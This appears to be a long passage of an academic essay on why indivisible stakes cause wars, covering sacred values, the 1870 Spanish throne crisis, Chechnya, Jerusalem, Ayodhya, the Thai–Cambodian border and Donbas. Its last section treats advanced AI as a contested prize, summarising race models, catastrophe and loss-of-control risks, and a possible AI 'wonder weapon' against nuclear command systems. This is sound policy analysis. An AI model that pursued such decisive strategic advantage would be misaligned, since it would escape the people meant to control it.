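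Atran uses this evidence against Fearon's view that few issues are truly indivisible. He argues that people's emotional attachment can make a holy place "effectively indivisible", even though it may not be indivisible by nature. He also reports that leaders and populations have rejected deals over sacred values even when they were sure of the other side's intentions or had guarantees from a third party. The enforcer that Powell's lottery needs would not be enough to get such people to agree.

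Sacred values can also change how a party judges the costs of fighting. In studies in several cultures, participants would accept the deaths of most hostages in a military rescue but few or none under a diplomatic option. This gives some support to the assumption that people forgive losses in war more readily than losses in a compromise. Atran finds that people are most willing to sacrifice when they hold a sacred value and feel that their identity has fused with a group's. About a fifth of Gazans fit this description in a survey after 15 months of war. If people like this influence a decision, A's cost of fighting, cA, is smaller than one would estimate from casualties alone, and the bargaining range is smaller too.

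Their opponents may not realise this. Atran quotes the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency admitting in 2022 that he had misjudged Ukraine's will to fight. Such commitment is a form of private information that nobody can measure by counting military equipment.

### Values that yield and land that people redefine

Some psychologists doubt that sacred values are as absolute as their holders believe. In laboratory experiments, mostly with North American students, people who refused to trade a sacred value for money would often trade it for another sacred value, such as saving many lives. The psychologists call such values pseudo-sacred. Atran replies that fighters and suicide bombers have died for theirs. Their deaths show that some people put a value above their own lives, but not how many of those who express the same commitment in a survey would do so. Sosis observes that most people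 who speak of martyrdom for their land do not act on it.

If a sacred value is very large but finite, its holder will give way once the losses from fighting are large enough. The stake is then like the $100 object whose value has risen to $1,000. The parties will fight at a wider range of odds, but a concession is still possible. If the value is truly absolute, greater losses will not bring a concession, and the war will end only when one side can no longer fight. The Iranian surveys suggest that pressure may also raise the value itself.

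People may also keep a sacred value and change what it requires. Sosis argues that believers hold two ideas of a sacred land, one of the actual ground and one of an ideal place. Jews end major festivals with the words "Next year in Jerusalem", without specifying West Jerusalem, although that would be more accurate for most of them. The ideal city is indivisible, but the two halves of the physical city already hold separate elections and have limited contact. Sosis therefore advises negotiators to divide the land and leave the ideal intact.

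Religious authorities can relax specific rules without changing their central beliefs. During the 1991 Gulf War, Saudi Arabia officially did not admit Jews, but it reluctantly let in Jewish American soldiers, whose new identity tags listed them as "Protestant B".

Toft warns against assuming that people can easily undo what they have constructed. Unless someone can show that constructed beliefs are easy to change, Toft sees no reason to expect them to affect a dispute differently from natural indivisibility. Sosis agrees that change is hard but gives another reason, besides vague borders, why land is easier to divide than a temple. A temple's holiness comes from rituals, which change slowly, whereas the holiness of land depends more on stories, symbols and ways of speaking. Sosis draws mainly on fieldwork in Israel, so it is uncertain how well the argument applies elsewhere.

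A shared attachment to a place can even prevent a conflict. The political scientist Charli Carpenter, writing in Duck of Minerva, gives the example of Tuzla, a Bosnian city that avoided major ethnic clashes during the wars in Yugoslavia. Its mayor encouraged residents to think of themselves as citizens of one city, which could belong to all of them without being divided.

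## What disputes over thrones, territory and holy places show

If indivisibility causes wars, fighting should start because the two sides cannot find a compromise over the stake, and should become less likely once someone finds one. The Spanish throne is a standard example of an indivisible stake, but the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 broke out a week after the disputed candidate for the throne withdrew.

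### The Spanish throne in 1870

After a revolution drove out Queen Isabella II in 1868, Spain's new leaders looked for a king. In June 1870 Prince Leopold of Hohenzollern-Sigmaringen, a Catholic relative of King Wilhelm I of Prussia, agreed to take the throne. France did not want Prussia's ruling family on its southern border as well as its eastern one, and it threatened war when the plan became public in early July.

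Spain could have only one king, but it had more than two candidates to choose from. In 1870 the French government mainly wanted to keep Leopold out, and it could have accepted many other princes. In November the Spanish parliament elected an Italian, Amadeo of Savoy. This third candidate gave France most of what it wanted, and Prussia had to give up only a throne it had never held.

Leopold's father withdrew the candidacy on 12 July. The French ambassador then met Wilhelm at the spa town of Ems and asked him to promise never to approve such a candidacy again. This was partly a commitment problem, because Leopold's backers had arranged his candidacy in secret and might revive it. Wilhelm refused to bind himself for ever. Otto von Bismarck, his chief minister, shortened the report of the meeting so that it read like a snub, then gave it to the press. France declared war on 19 July.

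Both governments also had reasons to fight that had little to do with Spain. Bismarck thought a war with France would help unite the south German states with Prussia, and French ministers faced newspapers and deputies who wanted Prussia humbled. Historians still argue about how much of the crisis Bismarck planned. But Leopold was no longer a candidate when the war began, so the case supports Fearon's view that the real obstacle to a settlement usually lies outside the disputed issue.

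### Chechnya and Tatarstan

Chechnya, a republic in southern Russia, declared independence in 1991. Russia invaded in 1994, withdrew after a ceasefire in 1996 and invaded again in 1999. Toft argues that both sides treated the territory as indivisible, the Chechens because it was their homeland and Russia because it feared setting a precedent.

Toft compares Chechnya with Tatarstan, another republic that refused to sign Russia's federal treaty in 1992. Tatarstan settled in February 1994 for a separate treaty that gave it more control over its taxes and oil but kept it inside Russia. Both republics faced the same government in the same years, so a general fear of precedent cannot explain why only one of them got a deal. Toft attributes the difference to where the two peoples lived. Chechens were a clear majority in their republic, while Tatars made up slightly less than half the population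 of theirs, and most Tatars lived elsewhere in Russia. Chechen leaders therefore had a stronger claim to the whole territory and a better base for fighting for it.

The two republics also differed in other ways. Russian regions surround Tatarstan, which would have made independence hard to sustain, and its leaders were willing to accept less. Moscow did have some reason to worry about precedents. By 1998 more than forty other regions had followed Tatarstan in negotiating treaties, although none left Russia.

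After the 1996 ceasefire, Russia and the Chechen separatists agreed to postpone the question of Chechnya's status until the end of 2001. Neither side benefited from the territory in the meantime. The Chechen government could not control its armed groups, kidnapping became a business, and in August 1999 fighters based in Chechnya invaded the neighbouring republic of Dagestan. Vladimir Putin, who had just become prime minister, sent the army back, and his popularity rose sharply. Chechnya had been no easier to divide during the three years of peace, so security and domestic politics explain the timing of the second war better than indivisibility does.

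Toft adds that disputes are harder to settle when the parties look further ahead. Suppose a territory gives its holder a benefit of 10 a year and a war would inflict a loss of 60 on each side. If the discount factor δ is 0.9, holding the territory for ever is worth 100. With even odds of winning, each side expects 50 − 60 = −10 from a war, so either would rather give up the land. If δ is 0.99, the territory is worth 1,000 and each side expects 440, so neither will concede. A nationalist who thinks of the nation as permanent, or a believer who expects a reward after death, may accept losses that would deter someone with a shorter view. Such patience is most dangerous when the two sides cannot take turns or pay in instalments.

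After two wars that killed tens of thousands of people, Russia gave wide local powers and large subsidies to the Kadyrov family, former separatists who had changed sides. The Kadyrovs ran their own security forces and accepted Russian sovereignty. Moscow thus kept the title to Chechnya but gave up much of the control over it, as it had in Tatarstan. But it gave this power to a client, and had not offered the same terms to the separatists, many of whom would have refused them.

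### Split sovereignty in Jerusalem

The hardest part of Jerusalem to divide is a walled compound of about 14 hectares that Jews call the Temple Mount and Muslims call the Haram al-Sharif. Jews revere it as the site of the ancient Temple, and it contains the Dome of the Rock and the al-Aqsa Mosque. The Western Wall supports one side of it. At the Camp David talks of July 2000, Israeli and Palestinian negotiators could at least discuss sharing out the city's neighbourhoods. For the compound, American mediators and others suggested ways to divide sovereignty without building a wall through it:

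- The Palestinians would act as custodians of the compound, while Israel kept a residual sovereignty.
- The Palestinians would be sovereign over the surface and Israel over the ground below.
- The Palestinians would be sovereign over the compound and Israel over the Western Wall, and neither could dig beneath the compound or behind the wall without the other's consent.

The last of these was one of two versions that President Bill Clinton proposed to both sides in December 2000. The other would have given Israel sovereignty over the wall and the sacred space it is part of.

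These proposals took advantage of a difference in what each side values. Muslims worship in the buildings on the surface, and Jews revere the place where the Temple stood, whose remains may lie underneath. The rule on digging addressed a fear that dated from 1996, when dozens of people died in clashes after Israel opened a new exit to a tunnel beside the compound. But both sides wanted more than access and safety. Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, told Clinton that the Temple had not stood there. For many Israelis, a deal with someone who denied their history would have meant giving up their historical claim as well as the land.

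It is unclear whether the dispute over the compound prevented an agreement. The two sides also disagreed about refugees, borders and security, and participants have given conflicting accounts of the talks. Both leaderships accepted Clinton's December terms with reservations. By then the second Palestinian uprising had begun, after the Israeli opposition leader Ariel Sharon visited the compound, and in February 2001 Sharon defeated the prime minister, Ehud Barak, in an election. Negotiators had devised several ways to divide a holy site, but the talks ended before anyone could find out whether the two publics would accept one.

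Hassner blames failures of this kind partly on leaders who leave out religious authorities. *War on Sacred Grounds* treats Israel's handling of the compound in 1967 as a success, because military commanders talked to Jewish and Muslim clerics after capturing it. Israel left a Muslim trust in charge of the compound and sent Jewish worshippers to the wall. Rabbis disagreed about the compound, but Israel's chief rabbis ruled that Jews should not enter it, for reasons of ritual purity. Most observant Jews stayed away for decades, which made it easier for the government to leave Muslims in control.

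The book's other successful case is the 1979 siege of Mecca, when rebels seized the holiest site in Islam. Islamic law forbids fighting there, but Saudi clerics found grounds to let the army use firearms. In both cases, one government already had the force to control the site and needed religious backing for how it used that force. Getting that backing is easier than persuading two governments to share sovereignty.

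Hassner also gives examples of new holy places that eased conflicts over old ones. Rome took Jerusalem's place for many Christian pilgrims after the Muslim conquest made the journey unsafe. Hassner presents the Dome of the Rock as an alternative to Mecca, built when a political rival held that city, though historians dispute this account. These substitutions suggest that a sacred site can become more replaceable over time. But a substitute can also become hard to replace, as the Dome is now part of a site that nobody will give up.

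### Ayodhya's three-way division

Many Hindus believe that the god Ram was born in the northern Indian town of Ayodhya, on a spot where a mosque stood from the sixteenth century. In the 1850s, after clashes at the site, the British put up a barrier between the mosque, where Muslims prayed, and the outer courtyard, where Hindus prayed. This arrangement lasted until December 1949, when Hindus placed idols inside the mosque at night and the authorities locked the building. In December 1992 a Hindu crowd tore down the mosque, and about 2,000 people died in the riots that followed.

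In 2010 the High Court in Allahabad divided the disputed 2.77 acres equally among three parties: the infant Ram, whom Indian law allows to own property; a Hindu religious order; and the Sunni Waqf Board, which manages Muslim endowments. The Hindu side would get the area under the mosque's former central dome. In principle, this division was the compromise that an indivisible stake lacks, but all the parties appealed. The Supreme Court suspended the ruling in 2011 and called it strange, because nobody had asked for a partition. In 2019 a panel of mediators failed to produce a settlement.

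That November, five Supreme Court judges unanimously awarded the whole site to the Hindu side. They also held that placing the idols there in 1949 and demolishing the mosque in 1992 had been illegal, and they ordered the government to give the Waqf Board five acres elsewhere in Ayodhya. The judges thought dividing the site would satisfy neither side and would not bring lasting peace.

The Waqf Board accepted land in a village about 25 kilometres away. The Muslim Personal Law Board, a separate body, argued that Muslims could not exchange or surrender the land of a mosque, and it supported petitions for a review, which the court dismissed. Surveys of Israelis and Palestinians found the same kind of split over sacred values, between those who would accept a substitute and those who denied that one could exist. The new temple opened in January 2024, while the replacement mosque was still unbuilt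 in 2025.

The judgment did not set off riots like those of 1992. This gives Powell's argument some support, since a court that could enforce its decision settled a dispute that the parties could not. But the losing side was also much weaker. Hindus are about 80 percent of India's population, and the governing party had campaigned for the temple for decades. In the model, a side with little chance of winning a fight concedes even without a court, so Ayodhya cannot show that a ruling would hold between equally strong sides.

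The award also affected disputes elsewhere. A 1991 law requires all of India's places of worship except Ayodhya to keep the religious character they had at independence in 1947. Hindu groups nevertheless pressed claims to mosques in Varanasi and Mathura, and in December 2024 the Supreme Court told lower courts to stop registering new suits of this kind. A Muslim leader thinking of giving up Ayodhya for peace would have had to expect further claims, just as a government with several restless regions must expect further demands if it gives in to one.

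### The temples on the Thai–Cambodian border

Preah Vihear is an ancient Hindu temple on a cliff at the border between Thailand and Cambodia. In 1962 the International Court of Justice awarded it to Cambodia, and Thailand withdrew its forces under protest. The ruling settled who owned the temple, but the two countries later fought over the land around it, which they could easily have divided.

Opposition within Thailand blocked one attempt to limit the dispute. In 2008 the Thai foreign minister signed a statement supporting Cambodia's application to make the temple a World Heritage Site. Opponents accused him of giving away territory, Thailand's Constitutional Court ruled that he had needed parliament's approval, and he resigned. Thai and Cambodian soldiers clashed several times over the next three years. In 2013 the international court held that the promontory on which the temple stands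 also belongs to Cambodia, but much of the border remained in dispute.

Heavier fighting broke out in July and December 2025, partly around other temples. Dozens of people died in July alone, and hundreds of thousands fled. Politicians had little room to compromise. The Thai prime minister, Paetongtarn Shinawatra, lost office in August over a leaked phone call in which she spoke respectfully to Cambodia's former leader and criticised a Thai army commander.

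The current ceasefire dates from 27 December 2025, and the two sides disagree about what it means for the border. A Thai general said in August 2026 that troops should stay in the positions agreed under it. Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Information Minister* (2026) reports the Cambodian government's reply that the ceasefire is not a boundary treaty and did not give Thai forces a right to remain. The Antarctic Treaty avoids this kind of argument by freezing claims, but on the Thai–Cambodian border, the longer soldiers hold a hill, the stronger their side's claim to it may seem.

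Observers from ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, were monitoring the ceasefire in October, according to Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Cambodia Reaffirms Support for ASEAN Observer Team in Monitoring Border Ceasefire* (2026). The border question was still open in November, when Cambodia's prime minister said that President Trump was willing to keep supporting a peaceful solution, according to The Star's *Cambodian PM Manet shares Trump’s pledge for continued US support* (2026).

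Cambodia asked the International Court of Justice to rule on several more temples in 2025, but Thailand does not accept the court's jurisdiction and wants the two countries to settle the border between themselves. Thailand has a reason to avoid the court, which awarded a disputed temple to Cambodia in 1962. A court can end a dispute by awarding the whole of a temple to one side, but a country that lost everything in one case may not agree to another.

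### Donbas

Russia and Ukraine are fighting over land that they have already divided in practice. Russia occupies most of Donbas, the Donetsk and Luhansk regions of eastern Ukraine. Ukraine holds about 11 percent of it, as h.ua's *ЗМІ* (2026) reported in October. At talks in Abu Dhabi in November, Russia repeated its demand for the rest of Donetsk. Zoria (2026), in *Day one in Abu Dhabi*, describes this demand as unacceptable to Ukraine.

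Mediators have proposed several of the standard remedies. Meduza's *The U.S. proposes a demilitarized zone in Donbas* (2026) summarises press reports of an American plan from October. Neither army would occupy the zone. Ukraine would drop its bid to join NATO in return for investment and EU membership, and Russia would get relief from sanctions. *US floated idea of Ukraine ceding Donbas for NATO membership, Zelenskiy says* (Harmash, 2026) reports that by mid-November the Americans were instead asking Ukraine whether it would leave Donbas if it could join NATO.

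The Russian and Ukrainian governments both speak as if the disputed territory were indivisible. Putin said of the land that Ukraine would give up, "This is not their territory, it is the territory of historical Russia." A source close to the Ukrainian president's office told Meduza that Ukraine does not give up its territories. Both countries' constitutions also make compromise harder. Ukraine's requires a national referendum on any change to the country's territory, and Russia added Donetsk and Luhansk to its constitution in 2022.

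Ukraine's position is more flexible than that, because it is willing to discuss who controls the land separately from who owns it. The same source said Ukraine was ready for an immediate ceasefire along the front line, which would leave Russia in control of the land it has taken. President Volodymyr Zelensky has offered to hold a referendum if Ukraine receives a full package of security guarantees and money for its army and rebuilding. But he ruled out recognising occupied land as Russian under any arrangement (Percival, 2026, *Zelensky says U.S. raised territory-for-NATO trade-off*).

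The main obstacle on the Ukrainian side is security. The part of Donetsk that Ukraine holds includes fortified cities that protect the land to the west. NV's *U.S. demands Ukraine withdraw forces from Donbas, offers no concessions* (2026) cites a government source who complained that the United States was pressing Ukraine without regard to the risk of further Russian demands. Suppose, in the bargaining model, that each side has an even chance of winning a later war and would lose the equivalent of 10 percent of what is in dispute by fighting it. Ukraine could then hold out for at least 40 percent. If withdrawing cut its chance of winning from 50 to 35 percent, it could hold out for only 25 percent. Finland had the same reason to refuse Stalin's demand for a few small islands in 1939.

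NATO membership could solve this problem for Ukraine because Russia would lose much more by attacking again. But Putin has long called Ukrainian membership a red line, so the guarantee that might persuade Ukraine to withdraw would be a major concession for Russia. Domestic politics also makes a compromise harder. According to h.ua, a source close to the Kremlin said that Moscow could present gaining the rest of Donbas as a victory at home. A demilitarised zone would be harder to present that way.

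In early December 2026 the two sides had no date for their next round of talks. *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* (Fenbert, 2026) reports that European officials wanted to begin as soon as possible and that Britain and France accused Russia of stalling. Meduza's *Witkoff and Kushner hold talks with the national security advisers* (2026) reports that Russian officials were refusing to negotiate with the British and French leaders. If Russia expects to gain more by fighting, it has a reason to delay even if the land is easy to divide. Indivisibility partly explains what both governments tell their publics, but the fear of a later attack better explains why Ukraine will not make this particular trade.

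### How often territorial disputes lead to war

Individual cases cannot show how common these problems are, so wider comparisons usually use data on militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. The political scientist Paul Hensel (2000), in *Territory*, reviewed about 2,000 of these disputes between 1816 and 1992. Territory was at issue in a little more than a quarter of all disputes but in more than half of the roughly 80 that became wars. These shares imply that about 7 percent of territorial disputes led to war, about three times the rate for other disputes.

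In *Territorial Disputes and the Probability of War*, Vasquez and Henehan (2001) also found that territorial disputes were more likely to lead to war than policy disputes. Part of the difference could come from geography, since neighbours have more land to argue about and can attack each other more easily. It could also come from the data, which contain only disputes that had already become militarised and may not be typical. Senese and Vasquez (2003) tested for this sampling bias and found that the link between territory and war remained. In later work they argue that territory is the underlying cause and that states make matters worse by responding with alliances and arms races.

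None of this shows that indivisibility is the reason. Land is one of the easiest things to divide, and more than nine in ten territorial disputes in Hensel's figures ended without a war. Transferring territory can also shift the balance of power, so the same statistics fit a commitment problem at least as well. To tell the explanations apart, researchers need to compare land valued as a symbol with land valued for other reasons.

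### Measuring symbolic value

The Issue Correlates of War project, a database of claims between states, scores each territorial claim from 0 to 12, with up to one point per side for each of six features. Three features are tangible: resources, strategic position and a permanent population. The other three are intangible, or symbolic: whether the state sees the land as part of its homeland, whether it shares an ethnic or religious identity with the people there, and whether it ruled the land in the past.

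*Issue indivisibility and territorial claims* used this distinction to study claims in the Americas and Western Europe, and found that claims with more intangible value were more likely to lead to armed confrontations. This fits the theory, but the features measure indivisibility only indirectly. A government may fight for land where its ethnic kin live because it wants to protect them, and in that case it could accept a good guarantee of their rights instead of the land. Huth and Allee (2002) studied 348 territorial disputes between 1919 and 1995 and found that both ethnic ties and strategic value made governments more confrontational, so neither a symbolic nor a military explanation is enough alone.

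Religious demands give a more direct test. *Fighting with Faith* (Svensson 2007) examined conflicts between governments and rebels from 1989 to 2003. When either side made explicitly religious demands, the conflict was less likely to end in a negotiated settlement. A difference in religion between the two sides had no such effect. The parties' demands therefore mattered more than their religious identities, which is close to Goddard's argument about Ireland.

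Surveys can measure how people value land before their leaders bargain over it. Manekin, Grossman and Mitts (2019), in *Contested Ground*, used survey experiments in Israel to separate symbolic attachment to the West Bank from concern about security or material benefits. They found symbolic attachment in a substantial part of the Jewish population, including many centrist and moderate right-wing voters. They conclude that this attachment narrows the set of deals any Israeli government could accept.

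### Calling a stake indivisible after talks fail

Researchers often conclude that a stake is indivisible because the parties did not divide it. If they then use indivisibility to explain why the talks failed, the explanation is circular. Evidence from the time may not help much either, because leaders who are about to fight make absolute claims, sometimes only as a bargaining tactic.

A made-up example shows how large the error could be. Suppose that 40 of 200 disputes led to war and that indivisibility did not affect which ones did. A researcher later reads the speeches and labels the stake indivisible in 75 percent of the wars, where the language was fiercest, and in 25 percent of the other disputes.

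| | Became a war | Stayed peaceful | Share that became wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled indivisible | 30 | 40 | 43% |
| Labelled divisible | 10 | 120 | 8% |

The stakes labelled indivisible appear to be more than five times as dangerous, but only because of how they were labelled. Researchers can avoid this by scoring stakes from facts known before the talks began, as the claims database tries to do. However, such facts show only roughly whether the parties would refuse a share. Chechnya and Tatarstan would probably both have scored high in 1991, but only Chechnya's dispute led to war.

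Some cases in this literature would also pass such a test better than others. Someone judging the Spanish throne in advance would have called it indivisible and expected the crisis to end when Leopold withdrew. A map of Donbas would make the territory look divisible, but it would not show the military value of the part that Ukraine still holds.

### Shrines that communities share

The choice of cases can mislead in a similar way. Suppose pairs of communities share 1,000 shrines and fight over 20 of them. If a researcher hears about all 20 violent cases but only 10 of the peaceful ones, two thirds of the known cases are violent, although the true figure is 2 percent. Hassner's book may have this problem. It argues that conflict is inevitable wherever groups compete for a shrine, but most of its examples of failed remedies come from India and Israel. Two of those remedies, barriers and separate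 hours, have kept the shrine at Hebron open to both communities, though under military control.

The anthropologist Robert Hayden makes this objection in *Competitive Sharing of Supposedly Indivisible Sacred Spaces* (2018), arguing that the conflicts behind Hassner's model are exceptional. Hindus and Muslims in India, Muslims and Christians in the former Ottoman lands, and rival Christian churches in Europe have often used the same sites despite incompatible beliefs, though they have rarely shared them equally. The politically dominant community usually controls the main site and decides how it looks, but others may still worship there. The symbols change when a different community becomes dominant.

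Hayden finds that sharing a holy place causes the least conflict when one community is clearly dominant or an outside power is in charge, and the most when communities are still competing for dominance. The model of an all-or-nothing stake predicts the same, because a much weaker side concedes while near equals fight. Ayodhya also fits this pattern. The barrier the British put up there lasted about 90 years, and the arrangement broke down within three years of their departure.

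Hayden's evidence is therefore stronger against the claim that sacred sites always cause conflict than against the claim that rivals find it hard to agree on a division. A minority that prays at the edge of a shrine because it cannot challenge the majority has not accepted the majority's ownership. It may demand more once the balance of power shifts. A researcher who counted the shrine as peacefully shared would have missed this dispute.

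Researchers still do not know how often this happens. Hayden led a project on competitive sharing that covered sites in seven countries, from Portugal to Peru, but the sites were chosen because communities compete for them, so they cannot show what share of all shrines have violent disputes. To estimate that, researchers would need to list the shrines that more than one community used at a given date, whether or not anyone had fought over them, and follow each one through later changes in power.

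## Whether control of advanced AI is an all-or-nothing prize

Leaders also describe advanced AI as an all-or-nothing prize. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The prize in such statements is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most mental work as well as capable people, or superintelligence, which would far surpass them. If only one country or company could hold that prize, those competing for it would face the same problem as rivals for a throne.

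Much of what companies and governments compete for in AI is easy to divide or share. Companies can split revenue to the dollar, governments can trade computer chips in any quantity, and millions of people can use the same model at once.

Being first is a positional good, meaning its value depends on rank, and only one developer can have it. But finishing a week ahead may be worth little. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis of US-China rivalry, Delaney points out that no threshold gives the first country to cross it automatic supremacy. The gap in capabilities is what matters, and it can be any size.

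Only one country can have an AI lead large enough to disarm every rival. Unlike a throne, though, nobody has to hold it. Two countries with similar AI can each do without such a lead, and each may care more about denying it to the other than about having it. France had a similar aim in the dispute over the Spanish throne.

### Whether a lead could disarm a nuclear rival

The argument that one developer could gain a decisive lead starts with AI that can do AI research. A developer a few months ahead could use such a system to build the next one faster, so a small gap could grow quickly. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes a "wonder weapon" that might follow, one that overrides cyber defences and disables an enemy's command systems.

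Fearon doubts that this would work against a country with nuclear weapons. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that an attacker would have to destroy every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden warhead at nearly the same time. That would take thousands of steps that nobody could test together beforehand. A country worried about better missile defences could also smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States, yet its weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

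Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which the sides bid by running risks. AGI would help a side in a conventional war, but in a nuclear crisis, how much each side cares about the stake would still matter at least as much as AGI.

Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that if deterrence holds, the loser of the race to AGI can still defend its own territory but will have less influence elsewhere, because AGI would help the winner in proxy wars. The loss is then partial, so the two sides still have something to bargain over. But a country that thinks deterrence is about to fail might set its weapons to launch automatically, which would make an accidental war more likely. Believing that AI is an all-or-nothing prize can therefore be dangerous even if the belief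 is false.

### How a winner-take-all race reduces safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built an early model of such a race. It works as follows:

- Each of n teams has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1.
- Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first.
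- With probability s, the winner's AI works. It is then worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the others.
- With probability 1 − s, it causes a disaster that leaves everyone with 0.

The letter e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team does not care who wins the race, and if e is 1, it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All choose the same safety level, so each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth e when the AI works, which happens with probability s, so the team gains εse/μ. But if it wins, its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n on average. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, at

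s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if this number is above 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time.

If the winner gives the runner-up a fixed share of the AI's value, the relevant e becomes the difference between the two shares, divided by the winner's share.

| Winner's share | Runner-up's share | Chance of disaster | Each team's expected payoff |
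|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 10% | 44% | 0.28 |
| 80% | 20% | 33% | 0.33 |
| 70% | 30% | 13% | 0.44 |
| 67% | 33% | 0% | 0.50 |

An unequal split can be enough. Once the runner-up gets a third of the prize, neither team gains by cutting safety, and both expect twice as much as they would from a winner-take-all race. This is harder with more competitors. With five teams, each loser would need at least 80 percent as much as the winner to remove the danger completely.

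Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make the race more dangerous. If two teams with an enmity of 1 know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a leader with a close rival has to cut precautions to stay ahead. In the bargaining model of war, by contrast, knowing the other side's strength helps the parties find a settlement.

### Racing for part of the prize

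A race can be dangerous even when the losers keep a substantial share of the value. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race among three companies. Half of the industry's eventual value goes to a commercial leader, and the three companies split the other half equally. Arriving first does not guarantee the leader's prize. A company a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning it, compared with a third if all three are level.

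The race begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing companies are assumed to take 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 6 percent chance. Both assumed figures come from a scenario, so the comparison is better evidence about incentives than about the actual danger.

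The companies race because each wants the prize and because each takes into account only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 12 percent if speed no longer affected who won the prize, and to 49 percent if speed mattered half as much. In Gan's equations, sharing out half of the leader's prize equally would have the same effect as halving the importance of speed, because the incentive to race depends on the size of the prize multiplied by how much speed helps to win it. Companies can therefore race even for a partial prize, and dividing that prize further can slow the race.

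Gan also considers companies that publish every research finding immediately. None could get ahead, so all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Real companies publish late and keep some findings private, and their publications would also help foreign rivals.

In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI. Gan predicts that it will not slow the race. In the model, requiring every company to raise the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent would lower the chance of catastrophe only to 54 percent, partly because the companies would respond by racing faster.

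### Making the winner share

One proposal for dividing the prize is a windfall clause, in which companies pledge to give away part of any extremely large profits they make from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a pledge to the model by Armstrong and colleagues. The money goes to good causes rather than to the losers, but the pledge still narrows the gap between winning and losing if the losers value those causes.

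For example, take two companies with an enmity of 1 that each pledge to give half the prize to causes they both value 80 percent as much as their own profits. The winner's payoff is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 and the loser's is 0.4, so the effective enmity falls to 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. In the version where capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity. A company with a lead of 0.3 would raise its safety level from 30 to 54 percent.

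Bova and colleagues assume that the prize is divisible, and they find that companies often gain by signing the clause. A company need not worry about signing alone, because the clause can be written to take effect only if all its competitors sign. Ensuring that the winner pays is harder, because it may become powerful enough to disrupt the courts that are supposed to hold it to its pledge.

The winner of the AI race could refuse to share because nobody would be strong enough to force it to, whereas the difficulty with Powell's lottery was that the loser could refuse the result. Rivals could reduce this risk by giving each other resources such as chips or access to models before the race ends, but these would also help the recipient catch up.

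### Sabotage between rival states

States have no court to enforce a windfall clause, so they may try to stop a rival from winning. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that if one power raced for superintelligence alone, others would attack its data centres, first with cyberattacks and perhaps later with missiles. They call the resulting deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction". They also warn, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind. In the race model, that attitude corresponds to an enmity close to 1.

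Delaney breaks the prediction into three steps and gives a rough probability for each:

1. China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence (70 percent).
2. China would then sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months (60 percent).
3. The United States would back down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

Multiplying these gives about 25 percent. The figures are personal judgements, but they show that someone can find the logic fairly persuasive and still doubt the outcome. China might hold back because it fears retaliation or expects to catch up. The United States could also add computing power in small steps, none of which would clearly justify an attack, much as a state can take territory a little at a time.

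In this argument, the main cause of conflict is a shift in power. In Powell's model, a declining side never attacks if a fight would destroy half the prize or more. A nuclear war could easily destroy that much. Cyberattacks would destroy far less, which helps explain why Delaney considers them the most likely form of sabotage.

Rendall and colleagues question whether China is racing for superintelligence. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that nearly all promotion of the idea of a race for lasting dominance has come from people and companies linked to the United States. Rendall and colleagues worry that China may start racing if the idea becomes widely accepted. This resembles Goddard's account of Ireland, since a leader who has told the public that the winner takes everything will find it harder to defend an agreement to share.

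### Joint projects and their inspectors

Under some proposals, everyone would share exclusive control of advanced AI. Rendall and colleagues describe plans for an international monopoly on advanced AI research, modelled on the 1946 American proposals for international control of atomic energy. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* considers a smaller version in which developers build a system together. Armstrong and colleagues favour mergers because they reduce enmity and the number of teams.

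A joint project needs a host country, and the host could seize it, as Yugoslavia absorbed its zone of Trieste. Rendall and colleagues add that governments may refuse the monitoring needed to enforce a ban on outside projects, and that better algorithms may eventually let others build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. They think joint research on safety is more realistic, because it could succeed even if the other plans failed.

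The opposite plan is for one country to win first and share later. In 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed that the United States build a comfortable lead, use part of it to make time for safety work, and then use its strong position to set up an international system. Rendall and colleagues object that China might not wait, and that an American monopoly could also help a dictator at home. Delaney finds it hard to imagine any promise the United States could make beforehand that would bind it once it was dominant. One possibility would be to write a ban on overthrowing foreign governments into the AI's instructions, but Washington might not want to limit its options.

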